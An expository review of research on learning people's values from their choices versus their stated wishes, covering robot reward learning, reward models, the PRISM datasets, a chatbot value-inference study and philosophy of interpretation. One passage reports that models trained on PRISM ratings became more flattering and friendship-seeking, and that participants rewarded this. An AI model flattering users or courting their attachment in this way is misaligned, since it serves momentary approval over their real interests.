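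The hard case was the walker who wanted the pink goal but ignored the notches. This walker reached the pink goal in one maze but settled for yellow in the other two, where blocks enclosed the pink goal. The standard learner confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the walkers used the notches, the two learners performed about equally well.

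The researchers then showed replays of the same routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that the notches were passable and which goal the walker preferred. In the three easier cases, 98 or 99 per cent identified the preferred goal. In the hard case, 70 per cent did, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The participants' answers about preferences correlated more closely with the joint learner's (0.97) than with the standard learner's (0.76), although each correlation is based on only four cases.

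The study shows that people can reason about what another person has noticed, but the participants had a good deal of help. The researchers told them that the notches were easy to miss and that everyone heads for their favourite goal if they think they can reach it, so participants already had the list of possible construals and the human model. The joint learner had the same advantages, because the researchers had programmed the two construals into it. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple hard-coded model would not be enough in real settings, which contain countless more features.

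Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to joint inference, since how Alice pictures the city is part of her planner. Joint inference succeeds in the mazes because the designers assumed that walkers sensibly pursue what they want, given what they have noticed.

### When the learner's picture is missing something

In the mazes, the learner had the complete map, while some walkers planned with a simplified copy. The reverse can also happen, when the person notices something the learner has no feature for.

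Suppose that in every pair Maya saw, the gentle comment was also the more specific one. It told her which paragraph to fix, while the frank comment said only that the argument was weak. Maya values frankness over gentleness by 1, as her request suggests, and a specific comment over a vague one by 2. The gentle comment therefore comes out ahead by 1, and she picks it 73 per cent of the time.

This is a fourth explanation of her choices, and it doesn't assume that she is drawn to comfort. But a learner that can distinguish comments only as gentle or frank attributes the whole gap to gentleness. If it later shows her a gentle comment and a frank one that are equally specific, it will predict that she picks the gentle one 73 per cent of the time, but she will pick it only 27 per cent of the time. It also has no basis for offering the comment she would like best, which is both frank and specific.

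Besides a feature for specificity, the learner needs pairs in which the comments differ in gentleness or specificity but not both. As long as the gentle comments are always the specific ones, her choices reveal only the sum of the two weights, just as they revealed only the sum of value and pull.

Two parties can also use the same word for different things. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) give the example of an Aristotelian physicist who uses "motion" to explain changes of quality and a Newtonian physicist who uses it to explain how projectiles move. The two could not discuss motion productively. People narrow such gaps by talking and working together, and Rane and colleagues argue that AI systems will need to adapt to the people they talk to in a similar way.

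### Correcting a robot's features in words

A person choosing between two comments can't tell the learner that it lacks a feature for specificity, but they could say so in a sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses typed corrections in this way. The robot's reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the robot's distance from various objects. A feature set can be wrong because it lacks a feature, includes an irrelevant one, or defines one too narrowly.

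Suppose a robot carrying coffee passes over a laptop, and its owner types, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX passes the sentence to a language model, which makes up to three kinds of edit in a fixed order:

1. It adds a feature for distance from the laptop and writes the code to compute it.
2. It generalises that feature to cover all electronic devices, having guessed the intention behind the correction.
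3. It removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

Corrections determine which features count, and the robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each one. If the owner types "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX doesn't use the word "further" to adjust the weight.

The first tests used simulated users in a grid and scored behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). When a task required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99, compared with 0.83 for a method that began with an exhaustive list and removed items, 0.78 for asking the language model to rewrite the whole list in one step, and 0.69 for a method that could only add features. In longer simulated tasks with a robot arm, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it as the objects on the table changed, while the other methods got worse.

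Twelve real people then typed their own corrections and rated FLEX above the add-only and remove-only methods for understanding what they meant. When the researchers combined these corrections with an expert's demonstrations on a physical robot arm, FLEX recovered the intended reward by the end of the sequence. But the researchers had chosen the preference in advance and showed participants the ideal path alongside the robot's current one. The study therefore tested whether people could put a given preference into words well enough for the system to use, not whether FLEX could capture a preference they already held.

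The person's sentence starts each edit, but the language model names the features, and its instructions allow it to generalise only by properties the designers have already listed for each object. In one example, the list describes the laptop as rectangular, metal and electronic. Suppose the owner is worried because the laptop holds the only draft of her thesis. She would also want the robot to keep coffee away from her handwritten notes, but no listed property connects the notes to the laptop. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the language model's common sense handles widely shared preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones.

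FLEX also treats a correction as data in the sense defined earlier. The owner gave an order, and the system uses it as evidence about which features she has in mind. Whether the robot stays away from the laptop depends on the weight it infers from the demonstrations.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left unclear

FLEX relies on the person to notice a problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot look for gaps in what it has learned. In the paper's example, someone guides a robot's arm to show it how to carry coffee. She keeps the cup upright each time but passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup.

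To represent this, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality level:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(path))

φᵢ is the path's score on feature i, θᵢ is how much the person values that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it while demonstrating. The demonstrations depend only on the product of βᵢ and θᵢ. If that product is close to zero, the learner can't tell indifference from inattention.

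The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations. To judge whether a feature varies widely, it compares the demonstrations with those of simulated demonstrators, some of whom pursue the feature while others ignore it. It then names the feature it is unsure about, with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives a high β to the feature it named and a low β to the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

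With simulated users, this method generally recovered the true reward from fewer extra demonstrations than asking about randomly chosen features did. The evidence from real users is less clear. Twelve people guided a physical robot arm under three conditions: the robot asked for more demonstrations without comment, first carried out the path it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The learned reward's score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it asked without comment and by 0.016 when it showed its path.

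Most of that difference came from the way the robot weighted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. Without the weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by giving the robot grounds for assuming what the person was attending to.

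A second study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the new demonstrations with choices between two paths. The learner keeps what it has learned about the features that the demonstrations made clear, assumes that apparently irrelevant features have weights near zero, and starts afresh on the unclear ones. It then picks the pairs of paths for which the person's choice should be most informative, and these tend to differ in the unclear features. Maya's learner would need questions like these to separate gentleness from specificity, and it would also need a feature for each. With simulated users, the reward recovered after five questions was on average 13 per cent better than with the standard way of choosing questions.

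Twelve people also answered such questions. The learner recovered the intended reward better when it used this starting point or showed people which feature to focus on, and best when it did both. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. But participants did not report being able to express themselves significantly better, and they did not significantly prefer the versions with these explanations. One said they liked balancing the features on their own, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

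Those two comments point to a drawback of the method. When a robot asks someone to focus on a single feature, it assumes that she will ignore everything else when answering. The mismatch between the two construals shrinks because the person has adopted the learner's. If an assistant asked Maya to compare comments "for gentleness", it would learn how she ranks them on gentleness, but her answers would no longer reflect her liking for specific comments. In the simulations where only one feature was unclear, the explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued because the answers carried no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

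Neither study tested whether the robot could detect what real people had left unclear. The researchers gave participants the objectives, told the robot which feature was unclear, and used a predefined list of features. In the simulations for the first study, a language model shortened a list of eight features by judging which ones a "typical human" would consider necessary. This step could remove a feature that matters to someone with an unusual concern before the robot asks anything. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter to the person. That would catch features the robot wrongly thinks are important, but it would not recover those the language model had already removed.

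### Telling the person what the learner has inferred

A learner could also present its conclusion and invite the person to correct it. The robot did a version of this when it carried out its current best path before asking for help. Five of the twelve participants liked that condition best, the same number as preferred the explanation, and one said that seeing the path made its flaws easier to identify and correct. But a path doesn't show which weights produced it, and participants who had only seen the path often misidentified which feature the robot had failed to learn.

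It would be more direct for the assistant to tell the person what preference it has inferred. If it told Maya, "You seem to prefer gentle comments", she could answer, "No, I picked those because they told me which paragraph to fix." Her reply would correct the weight on gentleness and supply the missing feature. The robots in Merker and colleagues' studies named the features they were unsure about but did not report the weights they had inferred, so the studies don't show how well people would correct such a statement. It would also be hard for a chat assistant to make one, because an ordinary reward model has no readable weight on gentleness.

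Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, design a reward model that does have readable weights. The network first scores each reply on a set of named concepts and then combines those scores:

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ(x) · cₖ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, cₖ is the reply's score on concept k, and wₖ is the importance of that concept for this prompt. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck because the reward has to pass through the named concepts. A developer could look up the weight the model gives to honesty when someone asks for feedback on an essay, and change it.

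To train the model, the designers need labels showing which of two replies does better on each concept. These are expensive, so Laguna and colleagues tested ways of choosing which ones to collect. Choosing the labels that should most reduce the model's uncertainty improved its accuracy on the concepts faster than choosing at random. This made the model easier to interpret, with little change in how accurately it predicted which reply was preferred.

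A language model, rather than human raters, supplied the labels for this experiment. It judged the replies on ten concepts that the researchers chose: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The comparisons came from a dataset that does not rely on people's preferences. A high accuracy on "honesty" therefore means agreement with the language model's use of the word. Whether such scores match what human raters perceive is a separate empirical question.

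Maya would find neither frankness nor specificity among the ten. The model would have to explain her choices with the concepts it has, perhaps by giving helpfulness a high weight. She could read that conclusion and might well agree with it, but neither she nor the developers would learn from it that the assistant had missed what she liked about the comments.

### Starting from the person's objectives

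The methods described so far begin with a list of features and then adjust it. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose building the list from the person's own objectives. Someone planning car journeys might begin by saying that she wants to avoid traffic, construction work and tolls. In their workflow, she is then asked why each objective matters. Traffic and construction work matter because they take time, and tolls because they cost money. The questions continue until her answers reach objectives that seem fundamental and together cover the original list.

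The next step is to find something measurable for each fundamental objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds for time or peak acceleration for the risk of collision. This usually produces more measurements than the reward function needs. Shi and Knox therefore draw a diagram of which measurements causally affect which others. A measurement counts as covered if the reward function includes it or if all its direct causes are covered, and an algorithm finds the least burdensome selection that covers everything required.

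Finally, the person answers "would you rather" questions about invented trips, and the answers determine the weights. If only time and cost matter, and less of each is better, the unknown trade-off can be drawn as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Each question halves the remaining range, so seven answers narrow it to less than one degree.

The method is efficient because it treats every answer as exact. The learner never reconsiders a possibility that an earlier answer ruled out, so the answers can't contradict one another, but it also can't discover a mistake. Someone who answers as unevenly as Maya could rule out her own true weights with an early mistake. Shi and Knox present the method without an experiment, so there are no results yet from simulated or real users.

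This workflow gives the person more say over the list than the others do, but it still has to turn her objectives into measurements. Suppose Maya is asked why she wants frank criticism. If she says she wants to write better essays, her grades might serve as a measure, but there is no obvious measure if she says she wants her reader to take her seriously. Shi and Knox suggest breaking such an objective into more concrete parts, and they say that one may consider redefining it if no adequate measurements exist. The procedure therefore includes redescribing what she wants, but it does so openly, and Maya could object if she takes part in that step.

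### Could the person define the concept herself?

Maya could also teach the learner a concept by example. Laguna and colleagues' model learns each concept from labels on pairs of replies, and those labels don't have to come from a language model. Maya could add "tells me what to fix" to the list and mark which comment in each pair does it better. The method for choosing informative labels would reduce the number she had to give. The assistant would then use a distinction that she had drawn, unlike the robot that named a feature and asked people to focus on it.

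She would need to know that this was what she liked, and many people can't say why they choose what they do. It would also take far more effort than clicking on a comment. And the learner would still have to extend her labels to comments she had never seen, using whatever properties of the text its network had picked up. If every comment she marked also happened to be long, the network might learn to score comments by length. Maya could correct that by labelling some short comments that tell her what to fix and some long ones that don't, but only if she found out that the network was scoring by length.

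## Do people's stated judgements match the values inferred from their feedback?

Maya, who asked for frank criticism but mostly picked gentle comments, is an invented example. To see how often real people's words and choices diverge, researchers need both from the same people. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, contains both. Crowdworkers from many countries answered a survey about what they wanted from an AI model, then talked to several models and rated the replies.

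The working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the survey answers of 1,396 of these participants with their ratings of 29,347 replies. Whether the two matched depended on how the researchers measured the qualities participants said they cared about.

### Comparing survey answers with ratings

Chen and colleagues asked survey participants to rate, on sliders from 0 to 100, how important seven attributes of an AI model's replies were to them: helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity, and fit with the participant's own values. Most people rated nearly every attribute as important. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, though fit with one's own values averaged only 54.2. The researchers therefore used relative priorities, which show how much more a person cares about one attribute than about the others.

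Participants then held a median of six conversations each. Some were on any topic they liked, and others were about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every reply from 1 to 100. Comparing replies to the same message controls for how generous the rater is and how hard the request is.

The researchers let the weight that each person gives to an attribute depend on what that person had said about it:

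weight of person i on attribute k = βₖ + γₖ · Sᵢₖ

βₖ is the average number of rating points that go with having more of attribute k. Sᵢₖ is the relative priority that person i gave it in the survey. If people who say they care more about an attribute also reward it more, γₖ is above zero. If their words have nothing to do with their ratings, it is zero.

To estimate γₖ, the researchers needed to score how factual or how safe each reply was, and they tried three ways of doing so.

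| Measure | How it works for factuality | Average γ over the seven attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Text measure | Count the numbers and capitalised words in the reply | 0.00 |
| Combined text features | Weight twelve features, including length, by how well they predict which replies people find factual | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions | Use how factual other participants found the model that wrote the reply | 0.85 |

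These figures come from a single analysis that included all three measures. The researchers built the second and third measures from half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so no one's perceptions were used to predict their own ratings.

The third row shows that people who put factuality high on their list gave higher ratings to models that others found factual. Their stated priority was therefore related to what they rewarded, although the first row alone would suggest no such relationship.

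Models that scored well on one attribute tended to score well on all of them, with an average correlation of 0.92, so one possible objection is that some models are simply better than others. But when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of the wrong attribute, the average γ was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the right pairings. After they removed overall quality from the perceptions, γ fell to 0.29 but stayed clearly above zero. They planned the test of the text measures in advance but added the three-way comparison later, so that comparison still needs to be confirmed on new data.

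### How an analyst's categories can create a gap

Most of the text measures were poor proxies for what people perceived. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual participants found a reply (0.01 on a standardised scale), and the count of cautionary phrases had almost no relation to how safe they found it (−0.01). Length was more closely related to perceived factuality (0.09), although the survey had never mentioned length.

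A poor measure can make a consistent person look inconsistent. Suppose Maya adds 10 points to a comment for every standard deviation of frankness she perceives in it, and an analyst measures frankness by counting the faults the comment names. If nothing else in her ratings depends on that count, the analyst will find a weight of 10 × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the fault count and the frankness she perceives. The weight is 5 if ρ is 0.5, but only 0.1 if ρ is 0.01. In the second case, the analyst may well report that Maya claims to value frankness but doesn't reward it, even though she rewarded it every time. The apparent inconsistency arises because the fault count barely tracks what she means by frankness.

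This is one explanation of the PRISM results, and Chen and colleagues set out others that may also be at work:

- People may have limited insight into what drives their ratings.
- Averages over many raters are steadier than scores for single replies. That alone could help the perception measure, and those averages covered only replies that participants had picked as their favourite.
- What people reward may vary with the request. Participants gave length more weight on controversial topics, for example, and penalised refusals less. A single priority score can't represent this.

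The perception measure also describes whole models rather than individual replies. Someone who cares about factuality could favour a generally factual model without being able to tell which of its replies are true. To separate the explanations, the researchers suggest asking people about properties such as length and factuality, in both abstract and concrete terms, and then running an experiment that varies those properties independently.

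### Asking for shorter replies

Reply length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature in the study. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with ratings 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points higher for lists and headings and 2.14 points lower for refusals and disclaimers. The survey covered none of these properties, but participants could raise them in written feedback after each conversation. At least 7 per cent of participants asked for shorter replies at some point, and at least 24 per cent asked for longer ones.

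People who asked for shorter replies more often than for longer ones gave length less weight when rating. This held even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. The relative priorities from the survey, however, did not predict the weight on length. So participants could say something true about their own ratings when they talked about a concrete property of the text.

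The evidence has weak points. Chen and colleagues used automatic rules to find the requests, and a human coder's check suggested that the rules caught only about a fifth of them. About a quarter of the requests the rules flagged were false alarms. Requests written straight after a conversation also did not predict the weight on length in that same conversation, which makes the link less clear.

If the pattern holds for other properties, Maya would help her assistant more by writing "tell me which paragraph to fix" than by moving a slider for frankness.

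### How much does knowing the person help?

Chen and colleagues tested whether information about a person helps a model predict that person's choices, as it should if people differ in what they value. A model trained on participants' pooled ratings correctly predicted which of two replies a new participant had rated higher 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding the priorities that person had stated in a survey did not detectably improve the predictions, and adding demographic information made them slightly worse.

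Personal information raised the share of pairs predicted correctly by at most 0.13 percentage points. That gain came from using either the person's written feedback or a record of which models they had liked before, though the second result could easily be chance. A better method for learning from everyone's ratings, which used no personal information, raised the share by 1.11 points.

People varied widely in how much they cared about length. The average weight on length was 0.23, and people typically differed from that average by 0.17. But six conversations per person were too few to estimate individual weights reliably. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the average correlation between the two sets of estimates was just 0.02. Simulated participants with real, stable differences produced correlations almost as low, so the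 low correlation doesn't show that people are all alike.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants after two years to test personalisation on the people it was meant for. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which, and picked a favourite from the models' first replies.

| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings and adapted to this participant's | 31.8% |
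| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| Off the shelf | 22.0% |
| Off the shelf, with a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse group of people. After full conversations, participants rated the individually adapted model only 1.46 points out of 100 above the pooled one.

The results in the bottom row don't show that a person's words are a poor guide to what they will like. Models given a description of the participant wrote the shortest replies, and most of their disadvantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for length. Some descriptions contained only demographic facts, while others also summarised what the participant had said they wanted and how they had rated past replies.

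Participants' stated preferences were also fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although the share who used language models every day had risen from 5 to 32 per cent by then. Just under half edited their statement, usually lightly. Agreeing with an earlier statement is easier than writing it again from scratch, so this test may overstate stability. Still, the result suggests that people's general wishes can outlast a large change in their experience with language models.

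More data per person may make a difference. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers about their reading habits and tastes, then had them pick the one they preferred from each of 100 pairs of short literary texts. The readers agreed very little with one another. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8 per cent accuracy, and one trained on 15 reached about 70 per cent. The survey answers contained some relevant information, but a model that used both answers and choices did not necessarily do better than one trained on a single reader's choices.

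The readers' stated tastes may have failed for the same reason as the text measures in PRISM. The survey asked how much they cared about a gripping plot, rich characters and surprising content. But the texts were snippets of about 150 words, and Chung and colleagues say that they left out qualities found only in longer works, such as the arc of a story. Readers who cared most about plot therefore had little chance to show that preference.

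### When people agree on a word

PRISM participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 of these statements and found requests for truthfulness in 49 per cent of them and for each other value in less than a quarter.

Most of those who asked for truthfulness used words such as "factual" or "accurate" without elaborating. Those who elaborated wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Some wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science or peer review. Others wanted it to say things that are unpopular or politically incorrect.

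Suppose two participants both rate factuality as highly important, but one means agreement with expert consensus and the other means hearing every side. They each score two replies, one that reports only the consensus and one that adds a dissenting view. The first participant scores the consensus-only reply 20 points higher than the other reply, and the second scores it 20 points lower. Both have rewarded factuality as they understand it, but the two differences cancel out. An analyst who measures factuality by agreement with experts will therefore find that, on average, people who say they value factuality don't reward it.

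People's choices can also depart from their stated values because they have the facts wrong. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 conversations and found 12 replies with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. People like these may value truth as much as they say. A learner that used only their choices would infer that they don't, much as it would misread Alice, who went to the fast-food restaurant because she didn't know how to reach the bakery.

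The participants in the two-year follow-up also rewarded traits that few people had requested. A language model judged the models trained on PRISM ratings to be more flattering and more eager to befriend the user, and participants rated replies with those traits more highly even after the researchers controlled for length. Only 3 per cent of the original statements had asked for an AI that seeks a relationship. But the statements averaged 40 words and recorded whatever came to mind first, so people who left a trait out did not necessarily reject it. The ratings are also ambiguous because someone who enjoys flattery in a short test may not think it is good for them, which is the problem of taste and temptation again.

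Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also had to redescribe the statements, sorting them into categories adapted from an existing list of values, such as "Helpful, Friendship & Love". Two people independently coded the same sample and, even with time to think, often disagreed about which value a sentence expressed. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

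### Inferring values from a month of conversation

Ratings and rankings are narrow evidence, and a learner might do better with ordinary conversation. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested this in *AI and My Values* with a method they call the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). Twenty people in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' networks, chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot designed to act like a curious friend. Day's instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages.

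They also completed a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which covers 19 values, including achievement, tradition and care for nature. Participants rate how much each of its 57 items, three per value, is like them on a six-point scale. A language model then answered all the items on each participant's behalf, using only the conversations.

The model's answer exactly matched the participant's 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate. The 63.6 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each picked a number from one to six at random would land within a point of each other 44 per cent of the time (16 of the 36 possible pairs).

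Agreement also varied a great deal between values.

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 75% | 0.01 |
| Wealth and material power | 49% | 0.11 |
| Protecting one's public image | 51% | 0.07 |

Weighted kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs, and counts large misses more heavily than small ones. On the freedom to develop one's own ideas, the model came close three times out of four but had a kappa of almost zero. If nearly everybody rates a value highly, guessing "high" for everyone will usually be close but won't distinguish one person from another. The participants' own three answers on this value were also not very consistent with each other, so the questionnaire was not a reliable standard either.

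The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and to underestimate tradition. Individual cases show how it went wrong:

- It treated silence as indifference. One man rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought the subject up.
- It read too much into small details. It took a cheap kebab lunch as evidence that another man did not care about being wealthy.
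- It confused private feelings with concern for appearances. A woman had described herself as "embarrassed to exist", so the model gave her the highest score for wanting to avoid being shamed by others. She gave herself a 3 and said she didn't much care what other people thought.
- It exaggerated. A man who enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot received a 5 for wanting power over people, where he had given himself a 2.

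Most of these mistakes involve identifying which of the 19 values a statement expresses. The embarrassed woman had spoken quite clearly, but the model matched her statement to the wrong value.

Participants could also find the headings awkward. One woman found it hard to say whether she wanted a "secure and stable" society, because the words sounded politically conservative to her and she thought a society should be energetic. She and the model both had to express her view in Schwartz's terms, so even if their answers matched, they would leave out her point about energy.

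### Does recognising yourself in a portrait show that it is accurate?

At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values, and seven agreed that AI systems can have them. The 13 were judging AI in general after seeing some impressive examples, so any of them could have agreed while thinking their own portrait was wrong in several places.

In a more direct test, participants compared two charts of their values without knowing where either came from. One showed their own questionnaire answers, and the other showed the model's. Fifteen preferred their own and five preferred the model's. A person who couldn't tell the charts apart would have picked the model's half the time, so some of the five may have guessed.

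Others had reasons to doubt their own questionnaire answers. One realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale, and that she might be more opinionated if she took the questionnaire again. A third preferred the model's answers on the items where he had felt that his answer depended on the situation. In such cases, the model's answers may have been more accurate than the participants' own.

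Still, people can recognise themselves in a description that contains little about them. In another part of the study, participants rated how much various AI-written answers were "like me", from 1 to 6. On questions the participants had written themselves, answers based on their conversations averaged 4.83, compared with 3.70 for answers based on random values and 2.27 for answers designed to express the opposite of their values. The answers based on random values scored slightly above the middle of the scale, and some participants explained that these answers were pleasant and general enough to fit almost anyone.

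Judgements of "like me" also mixed an answer's content with its tone, as Yun and colleagues acknowledge. An answer that copied someone's habit of starting sentences with "hmm" could therefore feel familiar even if it got their opinion wrong.

A portrait can also come to match a person's answers because the person changes their mind. The man who had rated national security a 5 read the model's explanation that he never talked about it, and replied, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." If he then lowered his answer to a 2, the portrait would match it exactly without the model having learned anything new about him. A later paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), reports that some participants found the model's reasoning so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot, and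 that several noticed this happening.

Participants who revise their stated judgements to match the inferred values may have learned something about themselves, as people sometimes do from an outside view, or they may be deferring to a fluent explanation. Researchers can't tell which has happened from the participants' agreement, because it looks the same in both cases.

The 63.6 per cent figure is not affected, because participants filled in the questionnaire before they saw any explanation. They also chose between the charts blind. A stricter test could include another participant's portrait among the options, or check each portrait against what the person said and did over the following months.

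### Why self-report can't simply be the standard

VAPT counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the participant said about themselves, but people can be wrong about themselves. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements. In Chen and colleagues' summary of the argument, people explain their choices using theories about what would plausibly lead someone to choose as they did. The explanation is accurate if the theory happens to be right, but not if the real influence is hard to guess. A later experiment found that people can even explain choices they did not make.

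After each conversation in PRISM, participants rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice of favourite reply. Their stated reasons closely followed how well they thought the reply had done on that attribute (standardised association 0.55). They barely followed how much longer the reply was than its rivals (0.045), although length was the feature most strongly associated with participants' ratings of the replies.

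Participants may not have known that length was influencing them. But they found longer replies more informative, so "I chose it because it was informative" may accurately describe what they saw in the reply, even if length contributed to that impression. The form also did not offer length as a reason. People who asked for shorter replies in their written feedback did reward length less, so at least some participants understood how length affected their choices.

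Nisbett and Wilson's argument applies more to explanations Maya might give for her choices than to statements of what she wants. If she says "I picked those because they told me which paragraph to fix", she is making a claim about what caused her choices, and she could be mistaken. "I want frank criticism" doesn't explain any choice, so evidence that people misjudge the causes of their choices does little to undermine it. She might be wrong to expect that she will welcome frankness, but whether that error would reduce her authority over how the assistant treats her is a separate question.

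The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, so the answer depends partly on how the task presents the options. Maya thinks about criticism in general when she answers a survey, but when she compares two comments, she reacts to two sentences about the essay she has just finished. If she forms a preference afresh each time, she may have no stored ranking of frankness and gentleness that one method measures correctly and the other gets wrong.

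This has some support from the two-year follow-up, in which Kirk and colleagues had participants rate and rank the same four models in the same session. The highest-rated model was also ranked first only 68.8 per cent of the time. If two ways of asking the same question within minutes give different answers that often, we cannot expect perfect agreement between a person's clicks today and their general statement from last year.

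But constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. The order of the questions in the PRISM survey shifted the importance people gave to an attribute by at most 1.4 points out of 100. The reasons people gave in one half of their conversations correlated with those they gave in the other half at between 0.55 and 0.76, depending on the attribute. For the weights that Chen and colleagues inferred from the same people's ratings, the correlation was 0.02. Consistency doesn't prove that the stated reasons were true, since a person could keep repeating a mistaken theory about themselves. But instability is a much stronger reason to distrust the values inferred from these participants' ratings than to distrust what they said.

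## Must an interpreter describe other people's values in its own terms?

The woman who thought a society should be energetic had no way to say so in Schwartz's questionnaire. A better questionnaire might have included her word. But a critic could argue that every description of another person's values has the same fault, however good the questionnaire:

1. To attribute a value to someone is to describe it in some vocabulary.
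2. A learner has only its own vocabulary.
3. To describe a person's view in another vocabulary is to replace it.

If all three premises are true, a learner can't attribute a value to anyone without replacing their view with its own. More data would not help, and the problem would affect friends, translators and anthropologists as well as machines. The argument concerns only redescription, so a learner that avoided that problem could still treat Maya's request as data or override it.

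### Can a learner attribute a value without describing it?

An ordinary reward model has no words for values, but it can represent only values that depend on differences it can detect between comments. If a set of distinctions counts as a vocabulary even when the distinctions have no names, then a reward model has one.

A learner still needs a vocabulary when it is taught by example. Suppose a designer tells it, "Maya wants comments like these three." The three comments may share a tone, a length and a subject, so the learner has to settle which resemblance matters. Even an assistant that only obeys Maya's request for frank comments has to decide which comments are frank. The premise that attributing a value means describing it is therefore safe, as long as "vocabulary" includes any distinctions the learner uses to sort comments.

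### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

The premise that a learner has only its own vocabulary looks strongest when the interpreter and the person begin with nothing in common, a situation philosophers call radical interpretation. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what sounds he makes and what happens inside his body. The interpreter has to work out from these facts what Karl's sentences mean and what he believes and desires. Lewis wants the beliefs and desires expressed both in our language and in Karl's.

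Lewis is asking what makes it true that Karl has one set of beliefs and desires rather than another. He imagines an all-knowing interpreter to make that question vivid, though nobody could ever have so much information.

Donald Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker accepts as true. People accept a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so the interpreter has to infer both at once. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) gives the example of a companion who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". The two boats differ in the position of the smaller mast. The companion may have mistaken one for the other, but if he had a clear view, he more probably uses the word differently from you.

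Davidson and Lewis both think the interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the speaker is largely rational and right, an assumption called the principle of charity. They differ over how much weight to give to speech. In Lewis's reconstruction, Davidson's method relies at an early stage on what Karl would say in his own words. Lewis prefers to infer Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all of his behaviour, counting speech as one more kind of behaviour. The interpreter then works out what Karl's sentences mean and, last, how Karl would put his own views. A learner that treats "I want frank criticism" as one more choice Maya made follows a method close to Lewis's, although it can already interpret some English.

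### Whose standards does charity apply?

Under Lewis's version of the principle, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire, and she has to judge this by her own standards. Lewis anticipates the complaint that her standards are only our opinions, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

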